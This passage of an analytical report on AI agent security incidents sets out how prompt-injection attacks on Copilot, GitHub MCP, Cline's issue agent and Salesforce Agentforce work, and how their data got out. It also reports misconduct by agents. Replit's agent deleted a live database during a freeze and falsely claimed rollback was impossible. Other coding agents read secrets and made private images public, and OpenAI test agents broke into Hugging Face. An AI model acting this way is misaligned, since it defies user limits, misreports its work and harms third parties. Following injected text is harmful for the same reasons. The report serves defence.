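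The attacks began in the same way, with an outsider's email that Copilot retrieved when an employee asked an ordinary question. Copilot could again read emails, chats and files within the permissions the company had set, as Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) explains. The difference was in how the data got out. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes three routes:

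| What Copilot produced | How the data left | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|
| An image with confidential data in its web address | Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image | 15 November 2026 |
| A Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data | Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file | 11 November 2026 |
| Program code | The code contacted an outside server from a sandbox that should have had no network access | 17 September 2026 |

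Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took four to about seven weeks to fix the code sandbox flaw, which it rated critical, and roughly 12 to 16 weeks to fix the other two. As with EchoLeak, Microsoft made the changes on its own servers. A company that had read about the risk in October could have done little about the two remaining flaws except restrict what Copilot read or stop using it.

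Microsoft services sent the data out in the image and file attacks, much as a Teams service had in EchoLeak. Companies often look for data theft by watching for connections to unfamiliar servers. This method could miss these attacks because a Microsoft service made the final connection for Copilot.

Cato knows of no criminal use of these flaws, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Cato's researchers developed the attacks, and there are no known victims, although some press coverage suggests otherwise. Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), for example, has a headline about a "campaign" to steal data from "victims".

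Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft's defences against injected instructions stopped none of the three attacks, which partly supports this conclusion. But we can't tell from three successes how many other attempts failed, so Copilot may still have become harder to attack. Cato also sells AI security products, so it has a reason to emphasise the failures.

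Copilot's new abilities are the stronger evidence. Microsoft could close the route that EchoLeak used, but an assistant that also creates files and runs code has more ways to send data out. Customers find these abilities useful, so Microsoft is unlikely to remove them.

### Wide search, automatic starts and inherited access

Copilot's search can put a stranger's email and a confidential contract into the same context, where the email can influence what the model does with the contract. In a mailbox, the two can sit side by side for years without the email affecting the contract. The employee usually doesn't choose either document and may not know that either exists. This makes enterprise search useful to an attacker even if the agent has few other tools.

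Search was also central to a Copilot flaw that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), one click by the victim could expose emails, meeting details, private files and login codes. A stolen login code can help an attacker get into a different account, so the harm may extend beyond the systems the assistant can search.

None of the attacks on Copilot or Now Assist relied on an agent that starts automatically. The EchoLeak researchers had to make their email relevant to a question an employee might ask, and wait for someone to ask it. An agent that processes every incoming email would remove both obstacles, because the attacker's message would start the agent and enter its context.

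An automatic start can make it harder for an attacker to get data out. EchoLeak needed a program to display Copilot's answer and load the image in it. If an agent works in the background and never displays an answer, the attacker needs another way to send the data out, such as an email tool. ReLeak's file attack came closer to working unattended because Microsoft's background processing completed the theft, but an employee's question still had to start the attack.

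The damage also depends on which employee the agent is working for. If a junior technician had used Costello's two agents on the ticket, they could not have copied a record that the technician could not read. The administrator could read it, so the same ticket, agents and settings led to a leak. To know what its assistant can reach, a company therefore has to check the access of everyone who uses it, as well as the assistant's settings.

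Many employees can open files they have no reason to read, perhaps because a colleague once shared a folder with the whole company. This may do little harm while nobody knows the folder is there, but an assistant can find it in seconds. If someone moves from finance to sales and keeps their old permissions, their assistant can still search the finance files, and an email from a stranger may influence what the assistant does with them. Neither the EchoLeak report nor AppOmni's measures how much unnecessary access employees have, so they don't show how much it adds to the risk.

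## What has gone wrong with coding agents?

Coding agents have been involved in at least one real attack. In February 2026, someone published an altered version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. They had probably stolen the key they needed to do this through a second agent, which sorted Cline's bug reports. The attacks on Copilot and Now Assist, by contrast, were all demonstrations by researchers.

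Attackers have good reasons to prefer a developer's agent to an office assistant. It reads packages, documentation and bug reports written by strangers, as well as rule files and project templates that developers download to save time. It can also run commands, often on a machine that holds keys for publishing software. An attacker who steals one of those keys can put their own code on the computer of everyone who installs the software's next version, whereas a stolen contract exposes only one company's secrets.

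### Security advisories

A security advisory is a public notice that describes a vulnerability in a product, usually along with a fix. Coding agents "drive most of the new attack data", according to Help Net Security, which cites the advisory counts in OWASP's survey of 53 projects. These five have the most:

| Project | What it is | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 22 |
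| AutoGPT | General agent framework | 15 |
| Dify | Platform for building AI applications | 13 |
| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 |

These counts don't show that coding agents have the most advisories. The two coding agents in the table account for 33 of its 118 advisories, while n8n alone accounts for nearly half. The other 48 projects include 26 coding agents, so coding agents may still have the most overall. But since they make up 28 of the 53 projects, they would have about half of all advisories even if they were no more vulnerable than the rest.

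According to VPN Central, OWASP found that the number of advisories appears to follow a project's adoption and community activity as well as its autonomy. A popular project attracts more researchers looking for flaws, and a well-staffed one publishes more of what they find. A project with no advisories may be secure, or its maintainers may not be answering security reports, as happened at Cline for more than five weeks. The counts also leave out accidents that involved no attacker, such as Replit's coding assistant deleting a production database in 2025.

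Coding agents have some weaknesses that most office assistants lack, because they need controls on which commands they can run. Help Net Security describes two examples. In Cursor, an attacker could tamper with the agent's environment so that commands it ran without asking permission became harmful. In Codex, the agent's own output could change the limits of its sandbox.

### GitHub's official connector

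GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can open an issue, such as a bug report, on most public repositories. GitHub's official MCP connector lets an agent read issues, open files and propose changes.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes an attack on an agent using the GitHub MCP connector. The researchers set up an account with a public repository and several private ones containing personal information. They then put an instruction in an issue on the public repository.

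When the account's user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the instruction and followed it. It opened the private repositories and copied details from them into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The agent could read the private repositories because it worked through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The person who wrote the issue had no such access, so the agent was a confused deputy. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* identifies the lethal trifecta in this case, and a single connector supplied all three parts. A security team reviewing that connector alone could have found the attack path, but only if it recognised that a pull request can leak private data.

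The attack used the connector as GitHub intended, to read issues, open files and create pull requests, and didn't depend on a bug in it. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub can't fix the problem alone by changing its server, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* calls it an architectural issue. Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. A user who read every request could have stopped the leak, but Invariant Labs writes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It gives no figure, but experienced Claude Code users also often automate approval.

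Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also suggests limiting the agent to one repository per session, a rule that Invariant's software can enforce. This rule would have stopped the demonstration, because the agent had to read an issue in a public repository and then open a private one. It would also stop some useful work, such as updating a company's private application to match a change in a public library.

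In August 2025, GitHub began checking whether the connector's calls involving public repositories contain secrets, such as access keys. GitHub (2025) says this blocks a common way for injected instructions to steal credentials. The check is useful because keys are often the most damaging thing to lose. But a salary or a page of proprietary code doesn't look like a key, so the check would probably have missed the information that leaked in the demonstration.

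### Cline's issue-sorting agent

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent running on Claude to sort the issues people opened on GitHub. Anybody with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the agent's GitHub permissions let it read Cline's code, which was already public, and write to issues, but not change the code.

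The weakness was in a cache, where automated jobs keep files so they don't have to download or build them again. The issue-sorting job shared its cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who took over the sorting job could leave altered files for the publishing job, which had access to Cline's publishing keys. The security researcher Adnan Khan found in *Clinejection* that these keys could also publish ordinary releases.

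In Goel's pipeline scenario, the agent could start a release job directly. Cline's agent couldn't do this and held no publishing keys. Someone who checked only its tools and GitHub permissions would have seen that its shell access was dangerous, but might have missed the route to the keys.

Khan also tested the issue-sorting agent in a copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt, although Khan doesn't say how many there were. In the Arena, whose contestants included beginners, attacks on the same model succeeded only 0.5% of the time. A likely reason for the difference is that Cline's software inserted each issue's title into the maintainers' own prompt. The model received a stranger's words as part of its instructions, so its training to resist commands in tool results was much less likely to help.

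Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach Cline. After getting no substantive answer, Khan published the finding on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, and the exposed one stayed active. Cline had checked a management page, but it listed no active tokens.

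The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for Cline, and he passed the information on to Cline. Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens, but one still worked. On 17 February, someone used it to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program.

The altered version also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. The altered package was available for about eight hours, during which users downloaded it around 4,000 times, according to Aviatrix. Cline compared it with the previous release and found no other changes except the version number. Cline reports that the attacker took no user data. Its extensions for code editors were unaffected because the company had correctly replaced the keys for the main extension.

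The attacker probably got the token through the issue-sorting agent, but this isn't certain. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before the public disclosure, and called the agent the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material before Khan published the flaw, and then used the agent.

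People also disagree about how serious the incident was. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the altered package didn't start its background service. The separate investigation objects to Cline's low severity rating. Plate's assessment reasonably describes what happened to users. But a severity rating based only on the harm done would miss most of the risk, because the attacker chose what to add to the package and could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords from 4,000 developers' computers.

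Cline has removed its AI issue-sorting jobs and stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing keys. It no longer keeps a long-lived npm token, and each release now carries a cryptographic record of the source code and automated job that produced it. Staff must also test that old credentials have stopped working. Most of these changes would be sensible for a company with no AI agents, since stolen keys and altered caches are familiar problems. The agent gave strangers a new way to reach those keys and caches, which Cline said amounted to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

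### Altered packages

An attacker who can alter the software an agent runs doesn't need to mislead the agent. According to Help Net Security, researchers caught the first malicious MCP connector in circulation, postmark-mcp, after its maker had published fifteen clean versions. The next version added one line of code that sent data out. A company that inspected the connector before installing it could have found nothing wrong, so it would have needed to check every update as well. A model that ignored every injected instruction would not have prevented the theft, because it happened in the connector's own code.

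Like the Cline case, the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 began with a stolen publishing token. LiteLLM is a package that connects other software to language models, and dozens of agent frameworks use it. Attackers obtained its token through a compromised automated job connected to Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. They then published two versions with a backdoor, hidden code that gives an attacker access. The backdoor was available for about three hours. The package was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in that period, though many of these downloads were probably automated.

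Accounts differ on who carried out this campaign. OWASP attributes it to hackerbot-claw, an attack bot that had exploited badly configured automated jobs in open-source projects in February, and says the bot needed no human direction after launch. Help Net Security's summary gives no evidence for OWASP's conclusion, so it is weak support for the claim that no person was involved. Other reports describe signs that people directed the campaign. Both accounts could be partly right if, for example, a bot searched for weak projects and people decided what to do with the stolen tokens. Fully autonomous bots could make such attacks more common, because each could attack many projects at once without more skilled people.

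### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

In December 2026, it emerged that an official Alibaba Cloud service had sent instructions to its customers' agents. A developer had been using an agent with the company's command-line tool to look up storage, databases and bills. After about an hour of normal use, some requests began to return a long block of English text addressed to the agent, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

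The text asked for the user's login name, email address and public IP address. It also asked for the project's code repository address, the names of the agent and its model, and the agent's task, instructions and tools. The developer pointed out that the cloud queries needed none of this.

The developer sent nothing back and reported the episode on V2EX, a Chinese forum. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had returned the data, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any. The attempted prompt injection therefore has no known victim.

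The developer first checked whether someone was impersonating Alibaba Cloud's server. A separate program checked the server's certificate, which proves who operates a website, and found a valid one for Alibaba Cloud's domain. The computer had no extra certificate that would have let someone intercept and rewrite the replies. The text appeared only when a request included the exact string that identifies the official tool, even when another program sent it. The developer ran these tests on one computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud later confirmed that it had sent such prompts.

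In a statement on 2 December, the company described the text as a defence against abuse. It said frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered the defence, and that it would use the information only for security. It promised to take such measures only with conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

The explanation is plausible, since a cloud company needs to distinguish customers from abusive bots. However, the developer later received the same text after a single request, which doesn't fit a defence triggered by frequent calls. The system may have flagged the developer's setup as suspicious after the earlier hour of heavy use, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, reports that the text appeared even without an access key. It is therefore less likely that the system had flagged the developer's account, though it could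 have recognised the connection in some other way.

Alibaba Cloud also had a less intrusive way to identify some agents. *AI Mode*, a page in its documentation, describes a setting that customers can turn on to mark the tool's requests as coming from an agent. An abusive user could leave it off, so it wouldn't replace a defence against abuse. No public report links the setting to the incident.

Cornelißen notes that the same text had appeared elsewhere about 40 minutes before the developer's requests began to fail. James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, had published it after a website sent it to Kettle's AI testing tool. Nobody has confirmed that the two cases are connected. If they are not, more than one organisation may have been using such prompts.

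The valid certificate showed who sent the text, but not whether the agent should obey it. A customer can trust Alibaba Cloud to report the size of a disk or the amount of a bill without giving it authority over files on the customer's computer. Allowing the agent to connect only to Alibaba Cloud's domain wouldn't have helped either, because the instructions were to send the data to an address on that domain.

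A coding agent can't simply ignore instructions in error messages. If a program reports that a package is missing, the developer usually wants the agent to install it and try again. The agent therefore has to judge whether the suggested step belongs to the task. That can be difficult with a missing package, because the name might lead to malicious software. It should have been easier in this case, because looking up a cloud bill doesn't require the address of the user's code repository.

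## What has gone wrong with client-facing agents?

Anyone can write to a client-facing agent, and its tools may give it access to customer records, refunds or account settings. An attacker can message the agent directly through the chat window, whereas in EchoLeak the attacker had to wait for an employee to ask a question. The attacker's message then enters the same context as whatever the agent fetches from the company's internal systems.

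A company can't tell a client-facing agent to ignore the public, because serving them is the agent's job. If nothing checks whether an order or account belongs to the person asking about it, an attacker may be able to access someone else's just by asking. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in customer-service chatbots.

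### ForcedLeak

Salesforce makes customer relationship management (CRM) software, in which companies keep records of their customers and sales. Its Agentforce platform lets them build AI agents that work with those records. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a public website for potential customers, such as conference attendees, and their answers go straight into the CRM, as SecurityWeek explains.

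In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed an attack it named ForcedLeak, which began with this form. An outsider could hide an instruction among the answers, and Salesforce would save it as part of an ordinary sales lead. When an employee later asked an Agentforce agent about the lead, the agent would read the instruction, collect other data from the CRM and send it out. The registration of one web domain that Salesforce trusted had expired, so an attacker could have taken over the domain and received the data there. EchoLeak had also sent data out through an approved address.

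The agent in this attack works for an employee, but it reads text from the public, as a support chatbot does. The outsider never talks to the agent, so a company that looked for client-facing agents by listing its chat windows would have missed this one.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July 2025, and gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. The flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with the web form switched on. The score reflects how much damage an attack could do, and Noma's findings describe what attackers could have done, so ForcedLeak, like EchoLeak, is a demonstration.

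Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine that its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses (*Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*). It also secured the expired domain again. Both changes are meant to keep data from leaving, but strangers can still put text into the CRM, and a model may still follow instructions in that text, for example by altering a record.

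Salesforce made another change on 25 August, a month before the disclosure. Its *Security Advisories* page lists eight standard actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password, that now require confirmation because of prompt injection. All eight change or create something, so confirming them would do little against an attack that only reads records. Confirmation also won't help if the agent asks the customer in the chat and that customer is the attacker, who will approve the action.

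### Instagram's account recovery tool

People locked out of their Instagram accounts could ask Meta's AI-assisted tool, High Touch Support, to email them a password-reset link. On 31 May 2026, Meta discovered that strangers had been using the tool to reset other people's passwords, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The system sent the link even when the email address someone gave had no connection to the account. The stranger could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

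Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that the takeovers began around 17 April and that Meta notified 20,225 people. That is roughly 450 a day for six weeks. Meta calls its count an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners. The hijacked accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. SecurityWeek writes that many high-profile accounts were reportedly sold on the dark web.

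Early coverage and Meta's later version differ on whether attackers got past two-factor authentication. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) describes attackers changing the email address on an account and then completing two-factor authentication themselves. Meta's version, which draws on its own records, is probably more accurate. But Meta's total counts only people without two-factor authentication, so it would be too low if the early reports were right.

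Meta writes that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, which failed to compare the address given with the one on file. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI, but its explanation fits its planned fix, which is to make that comparison before any reset. Meta doesn't explain in the letter how much of the process the language model controlled. If the model only collected an address and passed it on, an ordinary web form with the same bug would have been just as easy to abuse.

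Either way, the system was a confused deputy, because it could reset anyone's password and did so for people who had no right to the accounts they named. It also had all three properties in Meta's own Rule of Two, because it took text from anyone, had access to sensitive accounts and could change them. Comparing the two addresses would have been the reliable check the rule calls for.

A more suspicious model might have refused some of these requests, but it couldn't have told a thief from an owner who had lost access to an old mailbox just by reading the chat, because both would ask for the link at a new address. Only outside information can separate the two, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof. Meta's database already held that information, and ordinary software could have used it without judging who sounded honest. Owners who really had lost their mailbox would then need another way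 to prove their identity.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it found the problem and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It also required a security check before anyone could log in to the affected accounts again.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, connects it to other systems those companies use, including Salesforce. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, let any website visitor contact it through Drift and kept its customer support cases in Salesforce (Cloudflare, 2025).

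Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. These tokens let one program use another on a customer's behalf without the customer's password. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to take Drift customers' data directly from Salesforce, without needing to mislead the chatbot.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* traces the theft back to March, when the attacker got into the company's GitHub account. Over the next few months, they downloaded code and explored Salesloft's systems. They then entered the Amazon cloud environment where Drift ran and took the tokens. Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected.

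In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into GitHub or why customers' tokens were stored in the cloud environment. A later summary of the investigation by the security firm Mandiant adds that the attacker used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens and stole secrets from its software's settings, but it doesn't explain how the attacker got the GitHub tokens.

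Cloudflare published a detailed timeline of how its data was stolen. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent hours over the following days learning how the support cases were organised. On 17 August, they copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August.

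Customers who ask for technical help sometimes paste in passwords or keys. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced the tokens and saw no sign of misuse. But the attacker seems to have been after credentials. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker searched the stolen data for Amazon keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A firm that had never heard of Drift could therefore have lost a key by including it in a support request to a company that used Drift.

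The damage varied with what each token could do and where it worked. A chatbot that passes on visitors' messages might need to create a support case or look one up, but Cloudflare's token let its holder list every kind of record in the system and export the cases in bulk. The tokens for Drift's email feature were narrower, opening only the mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift. Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker used them to access very few Google Workspace accounts.

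Okta, which sells login software, also used Drift, and the attacker tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce system. The attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses, as it explains in *The Salesloft incident* (2025). According to CyberScoop, many companies don't do this because someone has to set the restrictions by hand with help from every vendor involved.

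Some tokens also stayed active after they were no longer needed. The security company SpyCloud was breached even though it was no longer a Salesloft customer. Trend Micro says this suggests that nobody had deactivated its token.

Shorter access token lifetimes would have had limited benefit because the attacker also stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. About four and a half days passed between the attacker's first login and the export, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had about a 65% chance of falling between them. But an attacker who expected the replacement could have exported the cases immediately, since the export took only three minutes.

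A similar theft followed in late October 2025, when attackers began stealing tokens from Gainsight, which makes customer management software. They had access to tokens for more than 200 organisations, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). So the danger comes from any product that stores credentials for many companies, whether or not it contains a language model. Agents probably add to the danger because they are more useful when they connect to more systems, and each connection needs a credential.

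### Better models or narrower credentials?

| Case | Would a model that ignored injected instructions have prevented it? | Would narrower or shorter-lived credentials have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Yes | Narrower ones would have limited what leaked |
| Instagram recovery | Probably not | Little, without a check on who was asking |
| Drift | No | Yes, especially narrower ones |

ForcedLeak is the only case that depended on a model following a hidden instruction. A more resistant model would make such attacks rarer, and narrower access would limit the damage when the model fails. An agent answering a question about one sales lead rarely needs the records of other leads. If it could open only that lead, an attacker would get back little more than what they had typed into the form.

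Neither remedy fits the Instagram case well. The attackers never held Meta's credentials, so shorter-lived credentials would not have stopped them. A recovery tool also has to be able to reset any account, because anyone can get locked out. Meta could limit what the tool may do in a single conversation, for example by letting it send a link only to the address on file, but that would amount to adding the check that was missing.

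Drift customers would have lost the same data even if the chatbot had used a perfect model, so thoroughly testing whether it could be misled would not have protected them.

The Instagram and Drift attacks had real victims, while ForcedLeak was a demonstration. But prompt injection isn't necessarily the smaller danger for client-facing agents, because it can leave less evidence. Cloudflare could reconstruct the Drift theft from its logs because the attacker connected from unfamiliar addresses and used unusual software. If an agent had leaked the same cases after reading a malicious form, the logs would not have contained those clues.

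## Can the same privileges do harm without an attacker?

An agent can misuse its privileges even when nobody has misled it. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it not to change anything. No one has reported that text from an outsider influenced the agent.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was testing it and had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to make no changes. On 18 July, he posted that the agent had deleted his production database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

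Most of what we know comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) presents it as his claim. But Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's chief executive apologised, so the main facts are probably right.

The freeze evidently depended on the model obeying it. Lemkin's instruction was just more text in the context, and the agent could still delete the database. Security advice summarized on daily.dev is that developers should never treat instructions in a prompt as security controls.

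The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Replit's own documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes, as The Stack points out. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, but he eventually tried the rollback and got his data back, according to Vanlightly. If he had continued to believe the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

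The agent also produced fake data and test results, according to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*. Lemkin called this a cover-up. SFist (2025) describes his screenshots, in which the agent said it had "panicked". This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command, because a model asked to explain itself generates a plausible answer from its context, as it does for any other question. The agent's statements were false, but nothing public establishes that it made them to hide the deletion.

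Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists two changes that Replit made afterwards, neither of which relies on the model following instructions more reliably. Replit separated development databases from live ones, so the agent no longer has the privilege of changing live data while working in development. It also made rollbacks safer, so mistakes are easier to recover from.

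### Exposed passwords

A leak can't be undone. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It responded by reading all the environment variables, which are settings that programs on a computer share, and exposed live passwords. The assistant later acknowledged leaking passwords and tokens for human-resources software after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions.

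TechRadar published the story with tags for NordLayer, a security company, and its AI Scout product. The case therefore probably comes from NordLayer, which has a commercial reason to publicise it. We also can't infer from one vendor's example how often this happens.

A small experiment by the developer Roleke suggests that agents easily leak secrets even without an attacker. Roleke put realistic but fake secrets into six software projects, asked coding agents to look around and help with the set-up, and recorded every message the agents sent to the companies running their models. Every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run.

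Everything an agent reads goes to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers, so an agent can leak a password just by reading it. Roleke's "leaks" all sent passwords to Anthropic or OpenAI, which is much less serious than publishing them. But a company that has promised to keep its passwords on its own machines has still broken that promise.

Some leaks don't involve a choice by a model. Claude Code lets users approve a command once and select "Don't Ask Again", and it stores those approvals in a file on the developer's machine. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in places such as old versions of projects and saved agent conversations. The stored approvals are an ordinary software flaw that a better model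 would not have fixed.

### Published screenshots

In the largest of these cases, the agents were trying to help. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, reports that coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations, including a leading AI company. Some images showed customer billing records and an internal payments console.

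Developers often ask an agent to change a page and attach before-and-after pictures. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that GitHub's command-line tool could write text into a pull request but couldn't attach an image. People got round this by dragging the picture into a browser. The agents, which were working from a command line, created a new public repository, uploaded the pictures there and linked to them from the private pull request. Glow, which sells security software for AI, reproduced the behaviour in its lab.

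The developers saw the pictures they had asked for, so they had no reason to look further. Their employers were unlikely to notice either, because in 93% of cases the new repository belonged to the employee's personal account, and tools that search for leaked secrets generally read text, not images.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. From 10 July, the agents used login credentials they had found exposed on the internet, then ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, then locked away the main model involved,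 delayed training runs and tightened its test environments, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

For Hugging Face, this was an attack like any other, but no person chose the target. The agents were looking for answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

### Do accidents and attacks need the same containment?

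OWASP argues that the same privileges can do harm without an attacker, at least when agents act on live data without supervision. Its example is an accident at Replit, where the permissions that allowed the accident are the ones an attacker would exploit through prompt injection. According to Help Net Security, OWASP concludes that companies can no longer leave AI safety and AI security to separate teams. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also counts accidental harm by agents as a security risk.

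According to *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026), US government definitions of an "insider threat" depend on a person's access rather than their intent. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. A database receives the same delete command whether the agent misread its task or followed instructions in a stranger's email, and the command fails in both cases if the agent's credential doesn't allow it to delete live data.

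The argument applies to privileges but not to every defence. A filter that screens incoming text for injections would not have helped Lemkin, and the trifecta would not have flagged his agent if it read only his own instructions. The risk of an attack depends on how much text from outsiders an agent reads, while the risk of an accident depends on how much work it does. A busy agent that reads text only from one trusted employee could be nearly safe from attacks but still at high risk of accidents.

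Weaker barriers may also be enough to contain accidents. Replit keeps its development and live databases separate, so an agent that makes a mistake in the development copy will normally damage only that copy. But an agent under an attacker's control might look for the password to the live database.

The Hugging Face incident undermines this distinction. Nobody had hijacked those agents, yet they searched for credentials and exploited unknown flaws much as a determined intruder would. The screenshots are a milder case, in which the agents found a way around an obstacle. If agents treat a barrier as a problem to solve, a company has to build its safety measures to withstand attack, which is a stronger reason to combine the two jobs than the Replit case alone.

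The incident is still a poor guide to how an office assistant would behave. OpenAI had asked these agents to find and exploit software flaws, made them less likely to refuse, and given them some tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts.

### Is the risk new or inherited?

The other view is that agents mostly reveal a problem companies already had. Cosgrove (2026) makes the strong claim in the headline, *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, but the article's summary makes the milder claim that agents "amplify existing risks through inherited access". According to Docker, which sells software for isolating agents, a coding agent runs with its user's file permissions and credentials. If the user has too much access, the agent does too.

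Here is how far ordinary access control would have gone in each case:

| Incident | What ordinary access control could have stopped | What the model chose without being told to |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The deletion, if the agent couldn't delete live data | Running a destructive command during a freeze |
| Exposed passwords | The leak, if the machine held no live passwords | Reading every setting because one file was missing |
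| Screenshots | New public repositories in the company's account, but not in personal ones | Making private images public |
| Hugging Face | Use of the exposed credentials, if their owners had cancelled them, but not of unknown flaws | Attacking a company outside the test |

The password case fits the inheritance view well. Any program on that machine could have read those settings, and a careless script might have leaked them years earlier. An even better fit is a case daily.dev mentions, in which an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds using an access token that was unrelated to its task and allowed far more than it should have. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, lists a related mistake among common ones: giving an agent's connector full administrator access to a database it only needs to read.

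The Replit deletion fits less neatly because it resulted from the model's choice as well as its access. The agent had more access than it needed during a freeze, but the data's owner had explicitly withdrawn permission, and a human contractor with the same password would very probably have stopped.

The screenshots are the hardest case for the inheritance view. Developers normally have permission to create public repositories, and had for years. When they faced the same missing feature, they used a browser. If the permission was always excessive and agents only exposed it, then almost every employee has excessive access, because employers rely on people to know that a customer's bill is confidential and to worry about losing their job. A permission can be reasonable for a person and excessive for an agent. Companies that give agents their employees' permissions have therefore created a new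 risk, even though no entry in the access list has changed.

OpenAI hadn't given its agents any rights at Hugging Face. Exposed credentials are an old kind of mistake, and a human intruder could have used these, but in this case the agents decided on their own to try them. OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

So Cosgrove's milder claim holds up better than the headline. Fixing old permissions would have prevented the clearest accidents, and companies can start on that without waiting for better models. It wouldn't have prevented actions that are individually permitted but wrong for the job, such as the invoice agent renewing a subscription. The security company Darktrace argues that the question is often whether an agent's behaviour still fits its intended role, not whether the agent is technically allowed to act.

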